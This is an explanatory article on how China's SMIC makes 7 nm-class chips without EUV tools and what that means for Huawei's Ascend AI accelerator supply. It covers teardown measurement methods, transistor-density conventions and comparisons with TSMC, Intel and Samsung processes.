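# Chip manufacturing under sanctions and the supply of domestic AI accelerators

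## From silicon wafer to AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly large matrix multiplications. The strongest accelerators come from a supply chain that spans several countries. Nvidia, an American company, designs them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms to sell. South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The United States and several allies have cut China off from large parts of this chain, and Chinese companies are building their own version of it.

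It is hard for outsiders to know how much computing power the Chinese version can deliver. The companies publish little about their advanced production, so analysts cut open processors from Chinese phones, estimate how many wafers a factory can handle, guess what share of the chips work, and multiply the figures. China is the main case because its largest foundry, SMIC, makes fairly advanced chips in volume despite the sanctions.

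### Transistors, wires and light

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries billions of transistors and the wiring between them. Each transistor is a switch. Current flows from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, through a silicon channel, and the voltage on a third terminal, the gate, turns the current on or off. In SMIC's most advanced processes, the channel is a fin, a thin ridge that stands up from the silicon, and the gate covers its top and both sides. This lets the gate shut off the current more completely than it could from above a flat channel. According to Ahmad and Wagner (2026) in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a study of a Huawei phone processor for the research firm SemiAnalysis, a taller fin carries more current and a narrower one gives the gate better control, but fins that are too tall or too narrow become fragile and uneven.

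A chip's metal layers sit above its transistors, and engineers number them from the bottom up. The Kirin 9030, the processor that Ahmad and Wagner examined, has fourteen, M0 to M13. M0 makes short connections inside a standard cell, a small block of fixed height that designers tile to build a chip. M2 carries signals between cells. The wires get coarser towards the top, and their pitch, the distance from one wire to the next, grows from a few tens of nanometres at M0 to 4.6 micrometres at M13.

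A foundry builds all of this on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across, one layer at a time. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects the layer's pattern onto the film through a mask, washes part of the film away, and then etches or fills the areas that the film no longer protects. An advanced chip needs dozens of these cycles. The projection step is called lithography, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern one exposure can print. SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nm, which its best machines shine through a layer of water to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nm, can print finer patterns, but only ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never exported one to China. SMIC therefore has to make its finest layers with several exposures or extra processing steps, called multi-patterning, which raises costs and the chance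 of errors.

### What "7 nm" means

Foundries sell each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, under a name such as "7 nm". According to Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*, the number used to refer to two dimensions that were about equal for a long time: the length of the gate and half the pitch of the metal wires. Each generation shrank both by about 30%, which halved the area of a circuit (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.49), so twice as many transistors fit in the same space.

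In the mid-1990s chipmakers began to shrink the gate faster than the wires. Later they found ways to improve transistors without shrinking the gate much, but they kept lowering the node numbers on the old schedule. When Intel introduced its 22 nm node in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long, the half-pitch was 40 nm and the fins were 8 nm wide, and the node name had become a marketing term. Gwennap complains in *Nanometer Nonsense* that both leading foundries let customers advertise a "4nm" process that was really their 5 nm technology.

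Engineers compare processes by the contacted gate pitch, which is the smallest distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the metal pitch, which is the smallest distance between neighbouring wires. The product of the two is a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy. "7 nm-class" is still a useful label for processes that fit very roughly 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, although it doesn't refer to the size of any feature on the chip.

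### Following one accelerator

Huawei scheduled its Ascend 950DT accelerator for the last quarter of 2026. The 950DT is a better guide to Chinese production than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable accelerator of 2025. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the supply of AI computing power.

The 950DT starts as a design from HiSilicon, the Huawei arm that also designs the Kirin phone processors. HiSilicon has no factory. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until export controls ended that business in late 2020, and it has since turned to SMIC. Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren also design accelerators and also need a foundry to make them.

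SMIC is China's largest contract chipmaker and the world's third largest, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. It makes the 950's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, on its newest process, N+3. In March 2026 SMIC was still the only Chinese company able to make 7 nm-class chips, but Reuters reported that month, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Huali, the contract chipmaking business of Hua Hong Group, was preparing to make them too.

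Two accounts of where Hua Hong's process comes from differ, but both could be true. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing its two latest processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing*, which draws on Reuters, describes a collaboration with Huawei and help from domestic suppliers. Hua Hong plans to start with several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, whereas TSMC processes about 1.3 million a month, counting its older technologies.

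A finished wafer carries a grid of identical dies. The manufacturer tests them, saws the wafer apart and discards the dies that fail. The share that works is the yield, and it falls as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei's 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while its 950 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched to smaller dies because of yield, since it now depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's.

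The memory comes from a different kind of factory. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produces DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. It has also begun to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM dies. An accelerator needs HBM because its computing circuits sit idle when data arrives too slowly. Huawei lists the 950DT with up to 144 GB of memory and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

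Packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring. Its thousands of short connections move far more data than wires across a circuit board could. The resulting package is what most people mean when they count AI "chips". Mistakes at this stage are expensive because one bad joint can ruin two good logic dies and all the memory beside them.

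The packages then go onto boards and into racks. Huawei's design puts 64 in a rack and links up to 8,192 into a single system, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. In Epoch AI's model, it takes five months to get from the start of a memory wafer to a finished accelerator, so a production line that opens in the autumn adds nothing to that year's total.

### Two factors and a bottleneck

The amount of computing power that such a chain supplies in a year is a product:

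compute supplied = packages produced × performance per package

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia in 2026, each with roughly a seventh of the performance on paper. Huawei's total performance would then be about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

Four things limit the number of packages: the supply of logic wafers, the yield on those wafers, the supply of memory, and the capacity of the packaging plants. They do not average out. A package needs all its parts, so the scarcest one sets the output:

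packages produced = the smallest of (working logic dies ÷ dies per package), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per package) and (packages the plants can assemble)

Assembly losses then slightly reduce the number of finished accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM is enough for about 240,000 units of the 950DT in 2026, a limit that would not change even if SMIC doubled its output of logic dies.

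Analysts disagree about which input is scarcest. Epoch AI says it is HBM, while Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, say SMIC's 7 nm-class wafers are the more immediate constraint. These views are partly compatible because the scarcest input depends on the chip and the company. Huawei's 950PR has the same logic dies as its 950DT but probably uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, so extra HBM would not increase its production. Epoch AI also models only Huawei, while Liang and Li consider many chip designers. A small designer that has bought its memory but cannot get a place in SMIC's schedule is short of wafers, regardless of the national supply of either input.

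Performance per package, the second factor, depends on transistor density, die size, and the number of dies in the package, and gains in these three multiply. A die can be no larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more silicon put several dies in one package. Architecture and clock speed also matter, but density and total silicon area determine the rough magnitude of performance.

Huawei's planned performance gains depend heavily on packaging because transistor density is expected to improve little. The company projects that the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will have four times the performance of the Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20% over that time. The remaining gain is a factor of about 3.3 (4 divided by 1.2), most of which has to come from larger dies or more dies per package.

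Comparing single chips does not show how much computing power can be supplied in total. If wafers are the scarce input and Huawei puts four dies in a package instead of two, each package is about twice as powerful, but the same wafers fill only half as many packages, so the total supply of computing power does not change. A denser process does raise the total, because each wafer then carries more computing circuits. If memory is the scarce input, putting more logic beside each stack of HBM raises theoretical total output, though some of that logic may end up waiting for data.

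### SMIC's path to N+3

Process density is the part of this calculation that outsiders can check most directly, since anyone can buy a phone and send its processor to a laboratory. SMIC's most advanced known process was 14 nm until the summer of 2022, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, examined a processor for mining Bitcoin. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* concluded that SMIC appeared to have made it with 7 nm technology, the process that SemiAnalysis calls N+1. Some specialists doubted the label. Design & Reuse's *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (2022) pointed out that the fins were further apart than those of TSMC's 10 nm process, and TechInsights itself wrote of a step that might lead to "a true 7nm process". Most of that doubt ended in September 2023, when TechInsights found the second generation,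 N+2, in the Kirin 9000s, the main processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and a far more varied design than a mining chip. N+3 followed in the Kirin 9030 in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes it as a scaled version of the 7 nm-class technology, still well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The next Kirin, the 9050 Pro of September 2026, instead stacks two layers vertically, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026), and Huawei says its higher density does not depend on a finer process.

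These are phone chips, but they are good evidence about accelerators because the Ascend 950's logic dies come from the same N+3 process. Huawei also supplies its home-designed chips at commercial scale. In October 2026 the company said it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. However, the Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm², roughly a third of one Ascend 950 logic die, so a yield that is good enough for phones may be poor for accelerators. A phone on sale also shows only that the process works, not how many wafers SMIC ran to fill the order.

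When the Kirin 9030 appeared, observers disagreed about whether SMIC had made it on a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved version of N+2. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* notes that SMIC had published no roadmap that would have settled the question, so observers had to measure the chip.

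## How a teardown measures a manufacturing process

In a teardown, a laboratory buys a phone, takes the processor off the circuit board and works inwards until it can see single transistors. US law explicitly allows people to analyse chips this way, and Japan and the European Union have similar rules, according to *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, a guide by Torrance and James, two engineers at the Canadian teardown firm Chipworks.

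In a teardown of a chip made with a process such as SMIC's N+3, analysts measure a few lengths and use them to calculate how many transistors fit into a square millimetre. This density is partly a convention, because it also depends on what the analysts assume a typical circuit looks like.

### From the phone to a slice of silicon

Huawei mounts the Kirin 9030's memory in a separate package on top of the processor, with a thin wiring layer in between, so the laboratory has to remove the memory package first. This package also gives some information about how the memory chips were made. Ahmad and Wagner X-rayed a CXMT memory package from one version of the phone and inferred the size of the dies inside. The size fits a density of about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre, the known figure for CXMT's G4 process.

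Acid then dissolves the processor's package and leaves the die intact. From a photograph of the bare die alone, analysts can measure its area, tell a processor core from a block of memory, and often identify the manufacturer. In 2023 TechInsights identified SMIC as the manufacturer of the Kirin 9000s from features on its 107 mm² die.

The transistors are much too small for this kind of photograph. To reconstruct a circuit, engineers strip off the metal layers one at a time and photograph each from above with an electron microscope. A side view shows more about how the factory built the chip, so engineers studying the process cut a cross-section. For a modern chip, this is a slice less than about 100 nm thick, which goes into a transmission electron microscope (TEM). The microscope forms an image from electrons that pass through the slice. *Silicon Chip Teardown to the Atomic Scale* (James,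 2010) says that ten years earlier, a scanning electron microscope, which images surfaces, had shown the essential structure of a chip. By 2010 some gates were less than 70 silicon atoms long, and high-resolution TEM had become obligatory.

Different materials can look alike in grey electron images, so laboratories use X-ray spectroscopy to tell them apart. The electron beam makes atoms in the sample emit X-rays at energies characteristic of each element. Ahmad and Wagner meant to cut into the Kirin 9030's graphics processor to look for a second type of logic cell, and found rows with three fins of one polarity and five of the other. They needed spectroscopy to recognise that the slice had come from a neighbouring block of memory. The processor cores alone had left the layout of the fins ambiguous, but the memory helped the analysts conclude that SMIC prints one regular grid of fins, about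 32 nm apart, across the whole die.

### What each cut shows

Fins and even-numbered metal layers run in one direction, while gates and odd-numbered metal layers run at right angles to them. An image shows the spacing of a set of lines only if the cut crosses them, so a laboratory needs slices in both directions. Ahmad and Wagner call a slice across the fins a "fin-cut" and a slice along the fins, which crosses the gates, a "gate-cut". Their main measurements of N+3 were:

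| Cut | Quantity | Kirin 9030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin-cut | Fin pitch | 30–32 nm |
| Fin-cut | Cell height | 228 nm |
| Fin-cut | Pitch of M0 and M2 | 32.5 nm and 40 nm |
| Gate-cut | Contacted gate pitch (CGP) | 57 nm |
| Gate-cut | Pitch of M1 and M3 | 38 nm and 44 nm |

Cell height is easy to measure in a fin-cut because it is the distance from one power rail to the next, and each standard cell has a rail along its top and bottom edges. On N+3 these rails are 55 nm wide, more than twice as wide as the other M0 wires. The gate-cut also shows where the contact to each gate sits. On N+3 the contact is directly above the working part of the transistor instead of off to one side, which lets SMIC make the cell shorter.

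### How accurate the lengths are

The distance between planes of atoms in a silicon crystal is known, so an analyst with a sharp enough TEM image can measure the width of a silicon line by counting the planes across it. The US standards agency NIST and Sandia National Laboratories have used this method to calibrate reference samples for the chip industry. *High-Resolution Transmission Electron Microscopy Calibration of Critical Dimension Reference Materials*, by Allen, Headley and colleagues, reports an accuracy of a few planes, or roughly a nanometre.

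Commercial teardowns don't usually publish an error analysis, and even specialists have found it hard to agree on one. Orji, Dixson and colleagues (2016), in *Transmission Electron Microscope Calibration Methods for Critical Dimension Standards*, reported that after about a decade of using TEM to calibrate another type of microscope, there was still confusion about which errors to include. The slice's thickness and tilt, the microscope's focus and flaws in its lens all affect where an edge appears to be. GlobalSino's *Accuracy of CD (Critical Dimension) Measurements using TEM* cites a simulation in which such effects caused an error of about 10% for oxide films 1 to 1.6 nm thick. An error of 0.1 or 0.2 nm is serious for a film that thin, but negligible for a gate pitch of 57 nm.

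Pitches are also easier to measure than widths. Blur that makes every line look wider doesn't change the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines, and an analyst can average that distance over several lines. A cut 5° off the perpendicular lengthens the measured pitch by only 0.4%.

The choice of where to cut is probably a bigger source of error. Ahmad and Wagner warn that their figures for the shape of the fins are approximate because they come from a handful of cuts. In their sample of TSMC's N6 process, they measured an M2 pitch of about 43 nm, although they put the real pitch at around 40 nm. The measurement was probably high because the wires in that spot were sparse. A contributor to the forum on SemiWiki, an industry website, noted a larger discrepancy between two teardowns of TSMC's 5 nm process. One found a minimum pitch of 28 nm, while the smallest pitch in the other looked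 like 40 nm or more. Both could be right if the same layer contains lines at different spacings. A cross-section therefore proves that a foundry can make wires as fine as those in the picture, but it doesn't rule out finer ones elsewhere on the die.

### From two lengths to a density

Analysts mostly convert these lengths into a density using a formula that Mark Bohr, who directed process architecture at Intel, revived in 2017. In *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, Bohr argued that node names had become a poor guide to density. He wanted every chipmaker to publish one figure, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), that teardown firms could check.

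The formula uses two standard cells that appear in almost every design. One is a two-input NAND gate, among the simplest logic circuits. The other is a scan flip-flop, a much larger cell that stores one bit and includes extra circuitry for testing the chip:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in the NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the flip-flop ÷ its area)

Bohr chose the weights to reflect the mix of very small and very large cells in a typical chip.

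The two cells have the same height, so all that is missing is their widths and transistor counts. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* gives values that approximate industry practice: 4 transistors in a NAND gate that is 3 gate pitches wide, and 32 transistors in a flip-flop that is 19 gate pitches wide. With these values the formula becomes

density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) ÷ (CGP × cell height) ≈ 1.474 ÷ (CGP × cell height)

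On N+3, the gate pitch times the cell height is 57 nm × 228 nm = 12,996 nm². Dividing 1.474 by this area gives 0.0001134 transistors per square nanometre. A square millimetre contains a trillion square nanometres, so the density is 113.4 MTr/mm². TSMC's N6 has the same gate pitch and a cell height of 240 nm, which gives 107.7 MTr/mm².

These figures exactly match the ones Ahmad and Wagner published. They don't state which transistor counts and cell widths they used, but the values from Angstronomics reproduce both results and the densities they project for two future SMIC processes (137.8 and 163.6), so we can safely infer that they used the same convention. The 113.4 figure therefore depends on two lengths and the assumption that SMIC's cells have standard proportions, not on measurements of a NAND gate or a flip-flop on the Kirin 9030. Angstronomics acknowledges that the width and transistor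 count of large cells can vary between processes.

The density calculation also depends on how neighbouring cells in a row are electrically isolated from each other. Older processes use a double diffusion break, with two dummy gates at the boundary, while N+3 and N6 use a single break that takes up one gate pitch less. With a double break, the NAND gate would be 4 gate pitches wide and the flip-flop 20, and the constant in the formula would fall from 1.474 to 1.24. The density of N+3 would then be only 95.4 MTr/mm², 16% lower, with the same transistors and wires. Angstronomics gives the densest version of TSMC's N7 the same gate pitch and cell height as N6, but N7's double breaks lower its density to 90.6 MTr/mm².

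The choice of convention can change a density figure about as much as some real improvements in manufacturing. An article on SemiWiki about TSMC's 5 nm process put N7 at 101.85 MTr/mm², 12% above the Angstronomics figure for the same process. Roughly half of the gap comes from the gate pitch, because the article used the 54 nm that TSMC specifies, while noting that real cells have 57 nm. The rest seems to come from the flip-flop, since the article's numbers fit a cell with 36 transistors instead of 32. Counting 36 transistors would raise the figure for N+3 to 119.9 MTr/mm².

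Errors in the lengths have a smaller effect. If Ahmad and Wagner's gate pitch were off by 1 nm and their cell height by 2 nm, both in the same direction, the true density would be between 110.5 and 116.4. "Roughly 110 to 116, on the 32-transistor convention" would therefore reflect the uncertainty better than 113.4. The comparison with N6 is more reliable than either number alone, because the same laboratory measured both chips and used the same formula.

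### What Bohr density leaves out

A process can have more than one library of standard cells. Designers use short cells with few fins to save area, and taller cells with more fins where a circuit has to be fast. Published densities normally refer to the smallest cells. For TSMC's N5, Angstronomics calculates 137.6 MTr/mm² with two fins per transistor but only 92.3 with three, and notes that the average density of Nvidia's H100 accelerator is close to the lower figure. An estimate of an accelerator's transistor count based on the published density of its process could therefore be far too high. Ahmad and Wagner found only a two-fin library in the Kirin 9030, which reduces this problem for that chip, although they can't rule out other cells in places they didn't cut.

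The logic density figure also leaves out memory. Processors contain a lot of SRAM, the fast memory used for caches, and SRAM cells pack transistors more tightly than logic does. In the Kirin 9030's largest cache, a block that stores 128 kibibytes covers 0.0392 mm². If each bit uses the usual six transistors, the block holds about 160 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 113.4 million for logic. A chip with bigger caches therefore has a higher average density even if the process is no better. Bohr excluded SRAM for this reason and asked companies to publish the size of their memory cells separately.

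The formula also assumes that cells are packed edge to edge, which they rarely are in real designs. Designers leave gaps where the wires are congested and spread out circuits that get hot. WikiChip's *MTr/mm²* lists these hot spots among the metric's shortcomings, along with the lack of any figure for analogue circuits. Measuring the density a design achieves takes much more work. For its *Summary* (2026) of a processor core in Apple's A19 Pro, TechInsights extracted the standard cells that make up about 70% of a block of logic and worked out how efficiently Apple had wired them.

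Measuring circuit areas in die photographs is a cheaper way to check density. The medium-sized processor cores in the Kirin 9030 have almost the same architecture as those in its predecessor, which SMIC made on N+2, so comparing their areas is a fair test of the process. Ahmad and Wagner's dimensions imply that a standard cell shrank by 18% between the two processes. The cores shrank by about 22%, and a block of the largest cache shrank by 18%. Ahmad and Wagner think better layout probably explains the extra reduction in the cores. If SMIC's wiring had been too coarse for its smaller cells, the cores would have shrunk less than the cells did, so the density gain seems to carry over to finished circuits.

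### Other ways to count

The simplest alternative is to divide the number of transistors on a chip by its area. Bohr rejected this because the result depends heavily on the designer's choices, such as the size of the caches. He also thought gate pitch times metal pitch was too crude, since it ignores how engineers lay out a cell. For example, N+3's finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's newest processors, but its transistor density is much lower. Gate pitch times cell height is better, but it leaves out details such as the diffusion break.

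The choice of metric can change which process ranks as the densest. *7nm, 5nm and 3nm Logic, current and projected processes* (Jones, 2018) compared the four leading processes of the time on three metrics. GlobalFoundries had the smallest gate pitch times cell height, Samsung had the smallest memory cell, and Intel came first on Bohr's formula, which Intel had proposed. Jones considered none of the four significantly denser than the others, but still thought Bohr's formula was the best metric available. *Can TSMC Maintain Their Process Technology Lead* (Jones, 2020) explained that the formula removes the design from the comparison, so a desktop processor built for speed doesn't make its foundry look worse than a phone chip does.

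According to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*, the engineer H.-S. Philip Wong and his collaborators proposed in 2020 to replace the node name with three numbers: the density of logic transistors, the density of main memory, and the density of the connections between them. Wong argued that two-dimensional shrinking was ending and that the industry needed a way to measure other kinds of progress. These numbers describe AI accelerators better than Bohr density does, because they also cover the link to memory. But a teardown of a phone processor supplies only the logic figure for SMIC, because other companies make the memory and a phone doesn't need the dense connections of an accelerator.

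Bohr density also describes a single layer of transistors. Huawei's density figures for its stacked chips add up all the layers per unit of footprint, so they aren't directly comparable with Bohr density.

### Estimates before the teardown

Foundries' own claims can mislead people for years. When TSMC introduced its 5 nm process, it advertised about 1.8 times the logic density of its 7 nm process but published no dimensions. Analysts multiplied that ratio by the known density of 7 nm to estimate about 171 million transistors per mm². Apple's A14, the first chip on the new process, averaged only 134 million. SemiAnalysis' *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm², but Falls Short of TSMC’s Density* (2020) explained that Apple had reached just 78% of the theoretical density because memory cells were no longer shrinking as fast as logic.

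Angstronomics later offered a simpler explanation, which was that the theoretical figure was wrong. It measured a gate pitch of 51 nm and a cell height of 210 nm in two electron microscope images of a later Apple chip, the A15. Those dimensions give a theoretical density of 137.6 MTr/mm², and the A14 had reached 97% of it. TSMC had derived its 1.8 ratio from the layout of a complete Arm processor core, in which designers can trade area against speed, rather than from Bohr's formula.

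Something similar happened with N+3, except that the density figure came from a leak. Chen (2025), in *Kirin 9030*, a SemiWiki forum discussion, traced it to a post on the Chinese social network Weibo from 24 March 2025, which put the density at 125 MTr/mm². An X account repeated the figure the same day. Eight months later, Ganti (2025), in *Kirin 9030*, a Notebookcheck article, stated "roughly 125" as fact, called the process "5 nm-grade" and compared it to Samsung's 5LPE.

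The measured density of N+3 is 113.4, so the leaked figure of 125 was about 10% too high. The leak overstated SMIC's progress by a larger margin. Ahmad and Wagner's dimensions for N+2 give a density of about 93, so the leak implied an improvement of 35% in one generation, while the teardown found 22%. Nobody has explained where the 125 came from. Part of the gap could come from a different convention, since assuming a 36-transistor flip-flop would bring N+3 to about 120, but that still leaves 4%, and it wouldn't justify comparing the leaked figure with figures that use the other convention.

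Before the teardown, Chen and others on the forum used the Angstronomics formula to work backwards from the leak. Chen pointed out that if the gate pitch was more than 52 nm, a density of 125 would require wires too fine for double patterning, so SMIC would have overcome a major obstacle. Another participant guessed a gate pitch of 54 nm, a cell height of 220 nm and an M0 pitch of 40 nm. The first two give a density of about 124, but the real values are 57, 228 and 32.5 nm, so the cells were larger than guessed and the lowest wires much finer. Working backwards was a sensible way to test what the leak would imply, but many pairs of gate pitch and cell height give the same density, and a small error in the density can change the conclusion about how SMIC prints its wires.

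### Who does the measuring

TechInsights, based in Ottawa, is the established teardown firm. Private equity investors including Oakley Capital and CVC Growth own it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%*. It sells detailed reports. Teardown firms' customers are generally manufacturers who want to know what their competitors are doing and lawyers looking for evidence in patent cases.

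SemiAnalysis, a newer competitor, spent 18 months building a laboratory in Oregon and introduced it in June 2026 with a report on the Kirin 9030. The report advertises custom teardowns several times and says that TechInsights is up for sale and has invested too little in equipment. Tom's Hardware noted that no one had officially confirmed the sale. The report's headline is about N+3 having a finer metal pitch than Intel's 18A, a comparison that Ahmad and Wagner themselves call cherry-picked. All this is a reason to be careful with headlines but not to distrust the measurements, which SemiAnalysis has an interest in getting right if it wants customers for its laboratory.

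Independent enthusiasts also contribute. SemiAnalysis hadn't taken apart the Kirin 9020, for example, so it used a die photograph by Kurnal to compare the two generations. Photographs like these can show the area of each block, but not the pitches of the transistors and wires.

The Chinese government made this work harder for TechInsights on 9 October 2025 by adding the firm to its Unreliable Entity List. The listing bars TechInsights from doing business with organisations and individuals in China, as Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) reported. TechInsights had helped to reveal that Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator contained silicon from TSMC. It still analysed Huawei's next phone, and published its first findings on the Kirin 9030 chip two months after the ban.

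Most of what TechInsights found is available only to subscribers. The firm announced publicly that N+3 falls well short of commercial 5 nm processes, but gave no gate pitch, cell height or density. The paid reports contain the dimensions of every layer and the complete set of lithography masks, which would reveal a lot about how difficult the process is to run. TechInsights has long kept such details out of its public documents. When it first described SMIC's 7 nm process, eeNews Europe complained in *SMIC process is 7nm says Tech Insights* that the public documents left out the M1 pitch.

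Readers then try to fill the gaps from the wording of the summaries, sometimes wrongly. TechInsights described N+3 as a scaled extension of the older process, and Tom's Hardware, in *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, took this to mean that the gate pitch had hardly changed. Ahmad and Wagner later found that it had shrunk by 9.5%.

SemiAnalysis has published more for free, including the two lengths needed to calculate density (57 nm and 228 nm), but its analysis of the materials and manufacturing steps is behind a paywall. TechInsights doesn't publish its own dimensions, so people without a subscription can't check those lengths against a second laboratory's measurements. TechInsights' public conclusion and the areas in the die photographs agree with SemiAnalysis's measurements in direction, but the exact density of N+3 cited in public debate comes from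 one company's slices of one chip model.

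## How SMIC's process compares with TSMC, Intel and Samsung

SMIC's N+3 process fits slightly more transistors into a square millimetre than N6, which TSMC introduced in 2020, but fewer than the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung brought out the same year. Intel's 18A and TSMC's N3P are much denser still.

The table compares the densest standard cells of each process. An "m" means a laboratory measured the value, a "p" means a foundry or a reference work published it, and an "e" means it is an estimate. Densities calculated from lengths have the same mark as those lengths. A dash means there is no reliable figure. For SMIC, the year is when a phone using the process went on sale.

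| Process | CGP (nm) | Cell height (nm) | M0 pitch (nm) | M2 pitch (nm) | Density (MTr/mm²) | EUV | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 e | 252 e | 40 e | 42 e | 93 e | No | 2023 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 m | 228 m | 32.5 m | 40 m | 113.4 m | No | 2025 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 m | 240 m | 40 m | 40 e | 107.7 m | Some layers | 2020 |
| Samsung 5LPE | 54 p | 216 e | – | 36 p | 126.9 p | Yes | 2020 |
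| TSMC N5 | 51 m | 210 m | 28 p | 35 e | 137.6 m | Yes | 2020 |
| Intel 18A | 50 p | 160 p | 32 p | – | 184 p | Yes | 2025 |
| TSMC N3P | – | – | – | – | 224 e | Yes | 2024 |

Some rows are more reliable than others. Ahmad and Wagner give a cell height of 252 nm for N+2 but describe most of its other dimensions as percentage changes, so those values are calculated from the percentages. For Samsung's 5LPE, WikiChip lists a gate pitch of 54 nm, a minimum metal pitch of 36 nm and a density of 126.9 MTr/mm². SemiWiki says Samsung moved to cells six wires high at 5 nm, which implies a height of 6 × 36 = 216 nm. With that height, the density formula gives 126.3 MTr/mm², close to WikiChip's figure.

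The N3P density is the least reliable number in the table. Epoch AI puts it at roughly 224, twice the density of N+3. Angstronomics had earlier estimated 215 for the closely related N3E, using TSMC's claims about how much an Arm processor core would shrink. Similar claims had overstated the density of N5, but Angstronomics thought these were in line with the actual shrink in logic.

Huawei's own density figures don't belong in this table. *绝境突围的麒麟芯片* (吕, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Huawei puts the Kirin 9030 Pro at 155 MTr/mm², which would make N+3 denser than TSMC's N5. Huawei's figure is 37% above the Bohr density for the same process, so Huawei must count transistors differently.

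### Why N+3 has finer wires than Intel's chips

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis announced that the finest wires on SMIC's N+3 were closer together than those on 18A, Intel's most advanced process. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* repeated the claim but argued that N+3 was still less competitive than 18A. The claim about the wires is correct, as their spacing, called the M0 pitch, is 32.5 nm in the Kirin 9030 and 36 nm in Panther Lake, Intel's first processor on 18A, a difference of about 10%.

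However, Intel's 18A process also supports a pitch of 32 nm, slightly finer than SMIC's. Ahmad and Wagner think Panther Lake has a looser pitch of 36 nm because Intel used mostly tall, fast cells, while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* attributes it to Intel's new way of delivering power. The two explanations are compatible. 18A's fast cells are 180 nm high (5 × 36) and its dense cells are 160 nm high (5 × 32), so both are five M0 pitches high.

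M0 pitch is also a poor indicator of density, because it is the spacing of purely local wires and doesn't appear in the density formula. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology*, Intel's previous process, Intel 3, had an M0 pitch of 30 nm, so Intel made these wires coarser on 18A while raising density by about 30%. M0 wires all run in the same direction, so a finer pitch can at most make cells shorter, not narrower. One reader who commented on the headline missed this, squaring the 10% difference and concluding that the pitch alone should make SMIC's process 20% denser.

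In the next layers up, N+3 has a finer pitch than TSMC's N6 on M1 but not on M2 or M3. Its M1 pitch is 38 nm, a third less than on N6, because SMIC fits three M1 wires over every two gates while N6 has one per gate. The extra wires make it easier to connect transistors within a cell, but they complicate layout and patterning. TSMC used the same 3:2 ratio for N5 and went back to one wire per gate with N3E, and Intel has one per gate on 18A, so a fine M1 pitch is more a design choice than a sign of progress. M2, which carries signals between cells, matters more for whole circuits. Its pitch on N+3 is 40 nm, the same as on N6 and coarser than the 35 nm of N5. M3 is about 10% coarser than on N6.

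Intel can space its wires further apart because 18A delivers power from the back of the chip. On N+3, as on most processes, power and signals share the metal layers above the transistors. N+3 cells have five signal wires between their power rails but are seven M0 pitches high (228 nm ÷ 32.5 nm ≈ 7), because the wide rails take up the space of about two more wires. On 18A, tiny vertical connections bring power up through the silicon into each cell, and the whole cell is five pitches high. Moving the power rails wouldn't by itself shrink SMIC's cells to five pitches, because the fins and the gaps between them also need room.

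Intel (2026) says in a technical brief on 18A that backside power makes blocks of circuitry 6–11% smaller and cuts the worst dips in supply voltage roughly tenfold. It also makes the chip easier to print. Intel can pattern each layer from M0 to M2 with a single EUV exposure, and says that two of the lowest signal layers need up to 44% fewer masks. These savings help pay for the additional metal on the back. The figures are Intel's own and probably show the process at its best, but they explain why a company with EUV machines would choose a coarser pitch. SMIC has neither EUV nor backside power. It needs a long series of patterning steps to reach its finer pitch of 32.5 nm, so that pitch is partly an expense that Intel avoids.

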